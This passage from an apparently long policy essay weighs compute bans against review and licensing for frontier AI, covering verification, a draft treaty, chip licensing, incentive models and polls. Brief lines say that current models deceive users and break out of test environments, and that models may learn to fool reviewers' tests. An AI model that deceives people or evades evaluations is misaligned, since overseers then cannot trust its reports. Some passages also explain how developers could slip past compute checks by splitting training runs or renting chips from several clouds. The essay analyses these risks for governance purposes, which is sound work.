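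Sales records are a good place to start because there are few sellers. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them. Records show who bought the chips, but not where they ended up. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025.

A register of data centres shows where the declared chips are, and is most useful alongside sales records. Suppose companies in a country have bought 50,000 chips but the register lists only 46,000. On the table's assumptions, the missing 4,000 could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days, or one of 10^26 FLOP in about ten months. The gap is a serious problem for a strict ban but a much smaller one for a review trigger at 10^26 FLOP.

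Satellites can detect the heat, substations and transmission lines of large data centres. But aluminium smelters and desalination plants use comparable amounts of power, so inspectors have to visit suspicious sites. Power use also can't show whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

Inspectors can easily recognise a data centre, but finding out what its chips are doing is harder. They can rerun a sample of the declared computations to see whether the results match. In 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than serving customers did, so inspectors could require cables that were fast enough for serving customers but too slow for training. However, researchers at Google DeepMind have since trained models with about a hundredth of the usual connection speed, so this restriction may not work for long. Belfield describes a less intrusive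 check, in which an auditor sends a puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responds late may be in use for an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing else about the work.

Cloud companies can check their large customers' identities and plans, as banks do to prevent money laundering. These checks could stop an anonymous group from renting 10,000 chips. They don't cover developers that own their chips, and a customer could evade them by renting 2,000 chips from each of five companies, unless the companies pool their records.

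Whistleblowers can reveal things that satellites can't, such as falsified records or a plan that hasn't started yet. Even a secretive project needs researchers, technicians and suppliers, and some of them may be frightened of what they are building. But regulators can't count on someone coming forward when they need information, and a lack of reports is poor evidence that no one is breaking the rules.

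### Verification under the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would use nearly all of these methods. Member countries would have 120 days to move every cluster above the 16-chip limit into declared facilities, and would update their registers every 90 days. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use the monitors couldn't verify.

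American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written approval before any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The developer would have to show its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. Whistleblowers would get asylum, and contracts forbidding them to speak would be void.

Countries could also ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, which the host would have to open within 24 hours. That is long enough to delete files, but probably not to move thousands of chips unnoticed. A bigger weakness is that each inspection would need consensus on the executive council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly compensates by relying on each country's intelligence agencies.

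Enforcement would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a country with "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, and other members would agree not to retaliate. The threat might deter cheating. But a single government could decide that its evidence was credible, and the council would review the attack only afterwards, so faulty intelligence could start a war over a data centre that was serving customers.

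Models that people can already download are another gap. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of these were freely available. Nobody can recall them, so the draft would only forbid using more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further. A cluster of 16 H100s, which the draft would leave unmonitored, could reach that amount in about 73 days. The limit on further training would therefore be far easier to break in secret than the main cap.

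### The Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes building some of the enforcement into the chips. Its plan, called a Compute Pause Button, combines hardware controls with a global chip registry, customer checks, export controls and limits on how many chips manufacturers may produce. For each measure, the paper discusses who sets the rule, what stops people from breaking it, and how others can confirm that it is working.

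Under one of the measures, offline licensing, a chip performs a set number of operations and then stops until an authority renews its licence. At the speed assumed in the table, a chip licensed for 10^21 operations would stop after about 12 days. Ten thousand such chips could perform 10^25 operations between them, so a run of 10^26 would need nine renewals. The authority could halt the run by refusing any one of them. Intel already sells processors with features that it can activate later in a similar way.

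Al Ramiah and colleagues think a version that relies on the chip's built-in software could be ready within a year, but a skilled attacker could tamper with it or forge licences. Tamper-proof hardware would be much harder to defeat but needs several years of research. They concede that a developer could split a large run into many small ones that each stay under the limit. Serving customers also uses up operations, so a chip's count alone doesn't show whether it has been training a model. They also propose that chips encrypt a model's weights so that nobody could release it without a key, but the developer could still misuse the model internally.

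### Why applicants disclose and banned developers don't

A domestic review system needs much less enforcement than this. Besides notices and risk assessments, Belfield would require usage reports and audits for the biggest data centres. The developer supplies most of the evidence because it wants approval, and the government mainly has to catch developers who don't apply.

Suppose a model is worth $10 billion to Corrin, a review would cost it $500 million in delays, and the regulator refuses one application in ten. Applying is then worth 0.9 × $9.5 billion on average, or about $8.6 billion. If Corrin instead trains the model in secret and has a 30% chance of getting caught and losing it, the average value is $7 billion even without a fine, so Corrin does better by applying. Under a ban, obeying the law earns Corrin nothing, so with the same chance of getting caught, the fine would have to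 exceed $23 billion to make secret training a bad bet.

In reality, a secret model is worth less because Corrin can't openly sell it, and the threat of prison would deter many managers who would risk a fine. A review can also give companies a reason to cheat, as a ban does. If the regulator refuses 40% of applications, applying is worth only $5.7 billion, and Corrin would do better to cheat unless the fine exceeded about $4.3 billion. A strict review therefore needs some of the same inspectors and penalties as a ban.

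Applicants such as Corrin will readily disclose that a training run exists, but they have less reason to disclose a test that went badly, so reviewers need their own access. A total ban makes violations easier to recognise. An engineer who sees a large training run under a ban knows that it is illegal, but under a licensing system may assume that somebody got permission.

### What Washington and Beijing say

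Neither government has accepted a slowdown. President Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Scott Kupor, vice chair of the administration's Super Intelligence Force, argued more calmly in October that there is no "magical kill switch" to stop adversaries if America slowed down, as quoted by MeriTalk. In the same interview, he supported outside audits and wanted the government to be able to verify companies' safety claims. His objection therefore applies to America slowing down alone, not to review or to a slowdown that also bound China.

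China reacted angrily to the September essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for pacing. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. The phrase "Cold War playbook", which one report attributed to Xi Jinping, appeared in an editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

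The editorial mostly objected to the essay's plans to contain China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. Restrictions like these make it safer for America to slow down alone, because China would take longer to catch up, but they also make it harder to get China to agree to slow down. China's reaction is good evidence that it dislikes chip controls, but only weak evidence that it would refuse a more equal deal.

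Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, but this advantage would do little to prevent China from violating a training ban. On the table's assumptions, 10,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in four months, and China has far more chips than that. Its smaller total limits only how many large runs it can do at once.

### Whether one country gains by acting alone

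A review trigger is useful even if no other country adopts one, because thefts and escapes during testing start at the developer's own site, and most leading developers are American. If a 60-day review delayed every model by the full 60 days, it would use up about a third of a six- or seven-month lead, but it need not delay development if the reviewers work while training continues. A review trigger can't make foreign models safer. If a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, Americans can download them even if their own regulator objects.

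A national limit on the pace of AI progress gains time for safety research only while that country leads in AI, because once it falls behind, companies elsewhere set the pace.

A ban by one country prevents accidents at its own companies, which helps if the harm would mostly be local. It helps much less if a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, since an American pause might delay one by only about six months. Scher and colleagues think even a joint American and Chinese halt would probably last only a couple of years before a developer in a third country caught up, unless the two governments enforced it worldwide.

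Countries without frontier developers gain almost nothing by banning training at home. They can still require a review before a model is sold, as long as their market is big enough that companies would rather comply than leave.

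## When a ban does better than a review, and when it does worse

A government that can enforce either a review or a ban will make mistakes under both. Reviewers can approve a dangerous training run or refuse a safe one. A ban stops every safe run above its threshold, and it fails to stop a dangerous one when someone violates it. The choice between them depends on how often each mistake happens and how much damage it does.

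### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued about a similar choice. A traffic law can forbid driving faster than 55 miles an hour, which legal theorists call a rule, or it can require a reasonable speed, which they call a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule forbids before anyone acts, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules are easy to apply and predict, but they often fit badly, since 55 is too slow on an empty motorway and too fast in fog. A standard fits each case better, but somebody has to judge every case, and drivers and their lawyers will try to sway the judge.

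Posner's *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* (1997) summarises the simplest version of Kaplow's model, in which lawmakers compare the one-time cost of writing a good rule with the cost of judging one case multiplied by the expected number of cases. Suppose that writing a good rule for frontier training costs $100 million and reviewing one model costs $5 million (both figures are invented). The rule pays for itself after 20 reviews. With 15 new models a year, that takes 16 months, but California's threshold of 10^26 operations was already missing most of Anthropic's new models in its first year. *From Principles to Rules* points out that only a handful of systems and developers can be at the frontier at any time. On cost alone, case-by-case judgement looks better for frontier models and a fixed rule for the thousands of small ones.

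Posner doubts that lawmakers can do this calculation. They rarely have the numbers, and if they did enough research to choose between a rule and a standard, they would often have learned enough to write the rule. He thinks legislatures mostly copy earlier laws. This seems right for AI, since California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use the 10^26 figure from President Biden's 2023 order.

A ban isn't always a rule in this sense. It is predictable and easy to apply only if lawmakers define its terms first. The 10^24 cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is a rule, because a developer can calculate which side of it a run falls on. The Sanders–Casar ban on systems that exceed people in "most domains" is closer to a standard, so somebody would have to judge each system, and a violation could lead to prison. Vague terms can also stay vague for years. The Institute for Security and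 Technology noted in June 2026 that there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident under a cybersecurity law that Congress had passed four years earlier.

### A model of the two kinds of mistake

A simple model makes the tradeoff clearer. The values are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that a run is dangerous | 0.05 |
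| h | Harm from a dangerous run | 1,000 |
| b | Benefit of a safe run | 20 |
| m | Share of dangerous runs that reviewers pass | 0.3 |
| f | Share of safe runs that reviewers block | 0.1 |
| c | Cost of a review | 1 |
| e | Share of dangerous runs that happen despite a ban | 0.1 |

The expected loss per proposed run is:

review: qmh + (1 − q)fb + c

ban: qeh + (1 − q)b

Under review, dangerous runs that get through cause an average loss of 15, blocking safe runs adds 1.9, and the review itself adds 1, for a total of 17.9. Under the ban, dangerous runs that happen anyway cause a loss of 5, and the lost benefits add 19, for a total of 24. With no rule, the loss would be 50, so both rules are much better than none, and review is better than the ban.

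If reviewers pass half of the dangerous runs instead of 30%, review loses 27.9 and the ban becomes the better choice. The two are equal when

m = e + [(1 − q)(1 − f)b − c] / qh

which is about 0.42 for these values. The fraction on the right shrinks as the harm grows:

| Harm, h | Review is better if reviewers pass fewer than |
|---|---|
| 300 | Any share; review always wins |
| 1,000 | 42% of dangerous runs |
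| 10,000 | 13% |
| 100,000 | 10% |

For a large enough catastrophe, the benefits of safe runs hardly matter, and a ban is better if it lets through fewer dangerous runs than reviewers would. This is why people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone give little weight to AI's possible medical benefits. But the ban also has to work. If half of the dangerous runs happen anyway, for example because foreign companies carry on, then e is 0.5 and, at the original harm of 1,000, a ban is better only if reviewers would pass more than 82% of dangerous runs.

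### What the model leaves out

On average, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a million is equal to a certain loss of 1,000. But a society can recover from losing 1,000 and might not recover from losing a million. Someone who gives extra weight to irreversible harm will therefore prefer the ban at a lower m than the formula gives.

The model also covers only one run at a time. With the original values, the chance that a proposed run ends in disaster is 1.5% under review and 0.5% under the ban. Over 20 proposed runs, the chance of at least one disaster is 26% under review and 10% under the ban. The 20-run figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, which they may not be. If all reviewers use similar tests and one generation of AI models learns to fool those tests, m could stay near zero for years and then rise suddenly, with no sign of the change in the reviewers' good record beforehand.

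Reviewers may improve with practice on real models, and cutting m from 0.5 to 0.3 would be enough to make review the better rule again. But models may become harder to judge faster than reviewers improve, as the UK AI Security Institute's results on monitoring suggest. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that the government avoid overregulating for now while it builds the capacity to regulate competently if it has to. That makes sense if q is low today and officials will notice when it rises. The hacking forecasts of 2026 were repeatedly too low, which is a reason to doubt that officials will notice.

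A temporary ban also gives up fewer benefits than the model assumes. If society later recovers half of the benefits that the ban postponed, the ban's loss falls from 24 to 14.5, which is lower than the loss from review even at m = 0.3. However, the ban also postpones the dangerous runs, so the lower figure is right only if somebody uses the time to make those runs safer or to get better at spotting them.

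Finally, in the model, developers can evade a ban but not a review. If a fifth of dangerous runs skip review and reviewers pass 30% of the rest, then 44% of dangerous runs go ahead and review loses 24.9, slightly more than the ban. Fewer than a fifth would probably skip review, since developers have less reason to evade a review than a ban.

### Capture and routine approval

A regulator is captured when it starts to serve the companies it is supposed to control. This can happen without bribery, because reviewers depend on the companies for information, spend their days with company staff and may want to work for the companies later.

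AI Futures Project thinks well-run reviews of safety cases would be the best way to regulate frontier companies. But it expects companies to press assessors to accept that their AIs aren't risky, and thinks it is difficult to build an institution that can resist that pressure. It also fears that a badly run review system could crowd out cruder rules that are harder to game.

Repeated applications make the problem worse. Suppose Corrin, the hypothetical company from earlier sections, has a dangerous model and a 5% chance of persuading the reviewer each time it applies. If Corrin can revise its safety case and apply ten times, its chance of getting at least one approval is about 40%.

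AI Futures Project's remedy is to take a weighted average of several outside assessors' risk estimates for each company, using the same weights for every company. Corrin would then have to persuade several groups instead of one. This should help if one assessor is weak or friendly to Corrin, but it would help less if all of them rely on the same evidence from Corrin.

Companies can also lobby to weaken a ban by seeking a higher threshold, a narrower definition or an exemption. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) warns that a pause with a national security exemption could move AI work into the military, where it would be less transparent and safety work might be less competent. Still, lobbying to change a law is harder and more public than lobbying a reviewer, so a ban with a clear line is less vulnerable to capture than a review.

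A review can also fail because approval becomes routine, even without captured reviewers. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He concludes that companies will, if necessary, write one document for the law and another "for real". This is a good argument against relying on reports, but a weaker one against relying on reviewers who can test the model and question the staff, as outsiders did when they found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring.

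A high approval rate doesn't prove that a review has become routine, because developers may fix problems before they apply. The same ambiguity has made it hard to judge reviews in biology. A regulator could estimate m more directly by giving reviewers some safety cases with deliberate flaws and counting how many they pass, but this would take many flawed cases. If reviewers passed 8 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%, a range that includes the 42% at which the ban becomes better. Deliberate flaws may also be easier to find than a real model's hidden ones.

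### When nobody can show that a system is safe

Scher and colleagues would object to a review even if the reviewers were incorruptible. They think that nobody, regulators included, can yet align a superintelligent system, and that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, with millions of times fewer deaths at stake.

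In the model, reviewers who can't tell dangerous runs from safe ones pass both at the same rate. If they are overconfident and block only 10% of runs, they pass 90% of the dangerous ones, and the loss under review is 47.9, barely better than with no rule. If they realise they can't tell and refuse every run, the loss is 20, slightly less than under the ban, but only because the model assumes that nobody evades review.

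Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that companies should adopt rough safety practices early and revise them often, much as they develop their products. He opposes delaying AI until risk management is mature, which he thinks could take decades, as it has in other industries, and he equally opposes leaving AI unregulated in the meantime. His approach is sensible for risks that show up first as small failures, but it is a poor fit for a system whose first serious failure might leave no chance to revise the practices.

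A strict safety standard can also unintentionally become a long ban. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a company moving from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive work. The company divides its growing compute among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from AI Futures Project's judgements.

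One rule Gan tests caps the risk of catastrophe in any month, which is close to what an ideal reviewer would enforce. Gan sets the cap so that it delays development by a year if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes. The delay grows to 25 months if safety research is half as productive, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Under fixed limits on how companies use their compute, the dates stay the same and the risk varies. A government that announces a safety standard therefore can't also promise when the next model will arrive unless it knows how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

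In AI Futures Project's worked example, a safety-case system that keeps the United States ahead of China cuts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to around 40%. That is a big improvement, but a supporter of a ban could reasonably say that the remaining 40% is unacceptable.

### The benefits a ban gives up

Bostrom makes the most ambitious case against a permanent ban. Many people compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but he thinks a better comparison is risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that building it kills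 everybody, then building it immediately gives people longer lives on average than never building it whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33%. Bostrom also deliberately counts only people who are already alive. Anyone who cares about future generations will accept much less risk, because extinction would prevent all future lives, while a delay would mostly postpone them. And a person can refuse surgery, whereas one company's decision to build a superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk.

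Bostrom's argument is also much weaker against a temporary ban. On the same assumptions, with 1 person in 40 dying each year, about 12% of people would die during a five-year delay. If building superintelligence today carried a 20% risk, the delay would still lengthen lives on average as long as it brought the risk below about 10%. In his models, the best choice is often to wait, typically for less than ten years. The best wait is longest when safety research makes slow but real progress. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is hardly any, waiting achieves little.

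Thierer (2025), of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a more ordinary argument about lost innovation. He told Congress that European-style rules treat technology entrepreneurs as "guilty until proven innocent" and that the paperwork is hardest on small companies. This objection applies to licensing at least as much as to bans, because a broad licensing system might create paperwork for small companies, while a ban above a high compute threshold creates none. A review triggered only near the frontier mostly avoids the problem too.

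Supporters of a ban can reply that much of the benefit of existing AI is still to come. The guest in an interview summarised by Reed describes a large "product overhang", meaning that society could spend years learning to use current models better even if all new training stopped. That is plausible for office work and software, but less convincing for diseases that current models can't help to cure.

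Gan's model gives a rough estimate of what customers would lose in a pause. In one policy, the company spends a year using all its compute for safety research, then repeats its normal development path. Its total compute has grown fourfold by then, so the path takes a much smaller share and the rest goes to more safety research. Customers lose all of their AI services for two years, and 13% of the value over five years. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only about 70% as productive as assumed. If it is fully as productive as assumed, a policy with 7.5 months of preparation also leaves a risk of about 8%, and customers lose only 4.1% of the five-year value. These percentages are only as reliable as the guesses behind them, but they suggest that a pause with a definite end could cause a far smaller loss than a permanent ban.

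### Safety research that needs strong models

A ban may also prevent the research that would make it unnecessary. Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after a very capable system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use its abilities in their work. He therefore recommends reaching that point quickly and pausing before full deployment, an approach he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 on similar grounds.

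Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to do alignment research may not be good enough to solve the problem, and that the more capable ones that could solve it are more dangerous to build. They also argue that the early systems may be misaligned, in which case researchers would have to get honest work out of an uncooperative AI. The guest in Reed's interview adds that experiments on frontier models can only test systems less capable than a superintelligence, so some of the work has to be theoretical.

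Both sides have a point, but how much a ban would harm safety research depends mostly on where it sets the limit. A ban on models stronger than today's best would leave researchers plenty to study, since those models already deceive their users and break out of test environments. A ban that also took away existing models would do much more harm.

The effect of a ban also depends on what companies do with their compute while it lasts. Gan compares several rules across ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. A pause in which the compute for developing stronger models goes to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe in all ten, by 21 to 68 percentage points. The monthly risk cap lowers it by 74 points in the best case but raises it by 24 points in the worst. The pause is the cruder rule but is more reliable here, even though Gan assumes that regulators can measure risk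 accurately, which favors the cap.

### The jump when a ban ends

If companies keep buying chips during a ban on training, or researchers keep finding better algorithms, AI could advance suddenly once the ban ends. Researchers call the unused capacity an overhang. Bostrom fears that this burst of progress would be riskier than steady development, and that society would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first.

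Gan's calculations show that this need not be so. Suppose a company pauses for 12 months just as it starts working toward expert-level AI, and learns nothing about safety in that time. Its compute quadruples during the pause, which doubles the speed of its research in Gan's model. Waiting adds little risk, because the company's AI is still fairly weak. Afterwards the company spends less time in each of the more dangerous stages, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the chance of catastrophe, because the company spends that year with a much more dangerous AI.

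This result depends on two assumptions that people who worry about overhangs would reject. The first is that the danger of an advance depends only on its size, so making it in a week is no riskier than making it in a year. The second is that the calculation can stop when AI reaches expert level, which makes getting there faster look like a gain. Gan acknowledges that catching up quickly could add risk if rushing is itself dangerous. Rushing probably is dangerous, since a faster company has less time to test each model. The overhang is therefore a good reason to lift a ban gradually, or to limit chip production during the ban, but a weak reason to avoid bans altogether.

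### Whether a ban could pass

Many people who support a ban in principle think campaigning for one is a waste of time. Scher and colleagues concede that there is no political will for their treaty and suggest working towards it in stages, starting with transparency and measures that build confidence between countries.

Americans are worried about AI, but they don't clearly want it to stop. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents think AI is developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults in which people wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

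Support looks much higher when a pollster describes a particular bill. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters, including 63% of Republicans, backed a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, while 25% opposed them. The two polls are compatible, since a person can want useful AI to continue and superintelligence never to exist. But many of those voters had probably thought little about the bill, and a campaign about lost jobs or Chinese competition could change their minds. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% see a high risk of human extinction from AI, so that fear is common but far from universal.

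President Trump's opposition and the companies' money are probably bigger obstacles to a ban on superintelligence than public opinion is. The guest in Reed's interview is more hopeful, because fewer than ten company heads and political leaders might be able to slow frontier development substantially. If so, a serious accident could lead to sudden change.

Compulsory review hasn't had much success in the United States either, but it probably still has a better chance of being adopted than a ban, and this can matter more than which rule would work better. Suppose reviewers in the earlier model approve half of the dangerous runs. Compared with having no rule, the ban then saves 26 per run and review saves 22.1, so a campaigner who can push for only one should choose the ban only if it is at least 85% as likely to be adopted as review.

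That sum assumes the two campaigns don't affect each other. A loud campaign for a ban might make review look moderate and help it pass. It might also provoke the industry into fighting both. Bostrom adds that the public may ignore later warnings if calls for a pause go unheeded and no catastrophe follows.

### Review below a line and a ban above it

Most of these arguments apply to some systems more than others, which suggests using both reviews and bans. Governments could review ordinary frontier models, where reviewers have something to test and mistakes are more likely to be survivable, and ban systems so powerful that one mistake might be irreversible. The Sanders–Casar bill would have this structure once its pause ended, and so would the treaty, though with far lower thresholds.

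To see what this gains, we can apply the model to 20 ordinary runs with the original values and one run aimed at a far more powerful system. For that one run, we assume a 0.2 chance of danger, a harm of 20,000, a benefit of 400, and reviewers who would pass a dangerous system half the time. Everything else is unchanged.

| Scheme | Loss from 20 ordinary runs | Loss from the powerful run | Total |
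|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 358 | 2,033 | 2,391 |
| Ban everything | 480 | 720 | 1,200 |
| Review below the line, ban above it | 358 | 720 | 1,078 |

The combined scheme does best, but only if the line is in the right place. If the powerful run falls below the line and goes to review, the expected loss rises by 1,313, so the combined scheme beats a ban on everything only if the chance of this happening is below about 9%. If the harm is 200,000 instead of 20,000, that limit drops to 0.8%. This explains much of the disagreement between people who all support some kind of ban, and why Scher and colleagues set their cap so low.

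Even so, the combination helps with several of the earlier problems. Companies can't talk reviewers into approving a system above the line, because reviewers have no power to do so, although a company can still try to persuade them that its system belongs below it. A ban that covers fewer systems gives up fewer benefits, and researchers can keep studying the models that pass review. A legislature can also adopt the ban and the review requirement at different times, starting with whichever has enough votes to pass.

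The line then becomes the main target for lobbying. Since compute caps and capability tests have different weaknesses, a government could use both. The cap would forbid the largest runs, and tests during the permitted ones would oblige a developer to stop if its model came close to the forbidden abilities. The reviewers would have to order that stop while Corrin's run was still under way and the model still looked useful.
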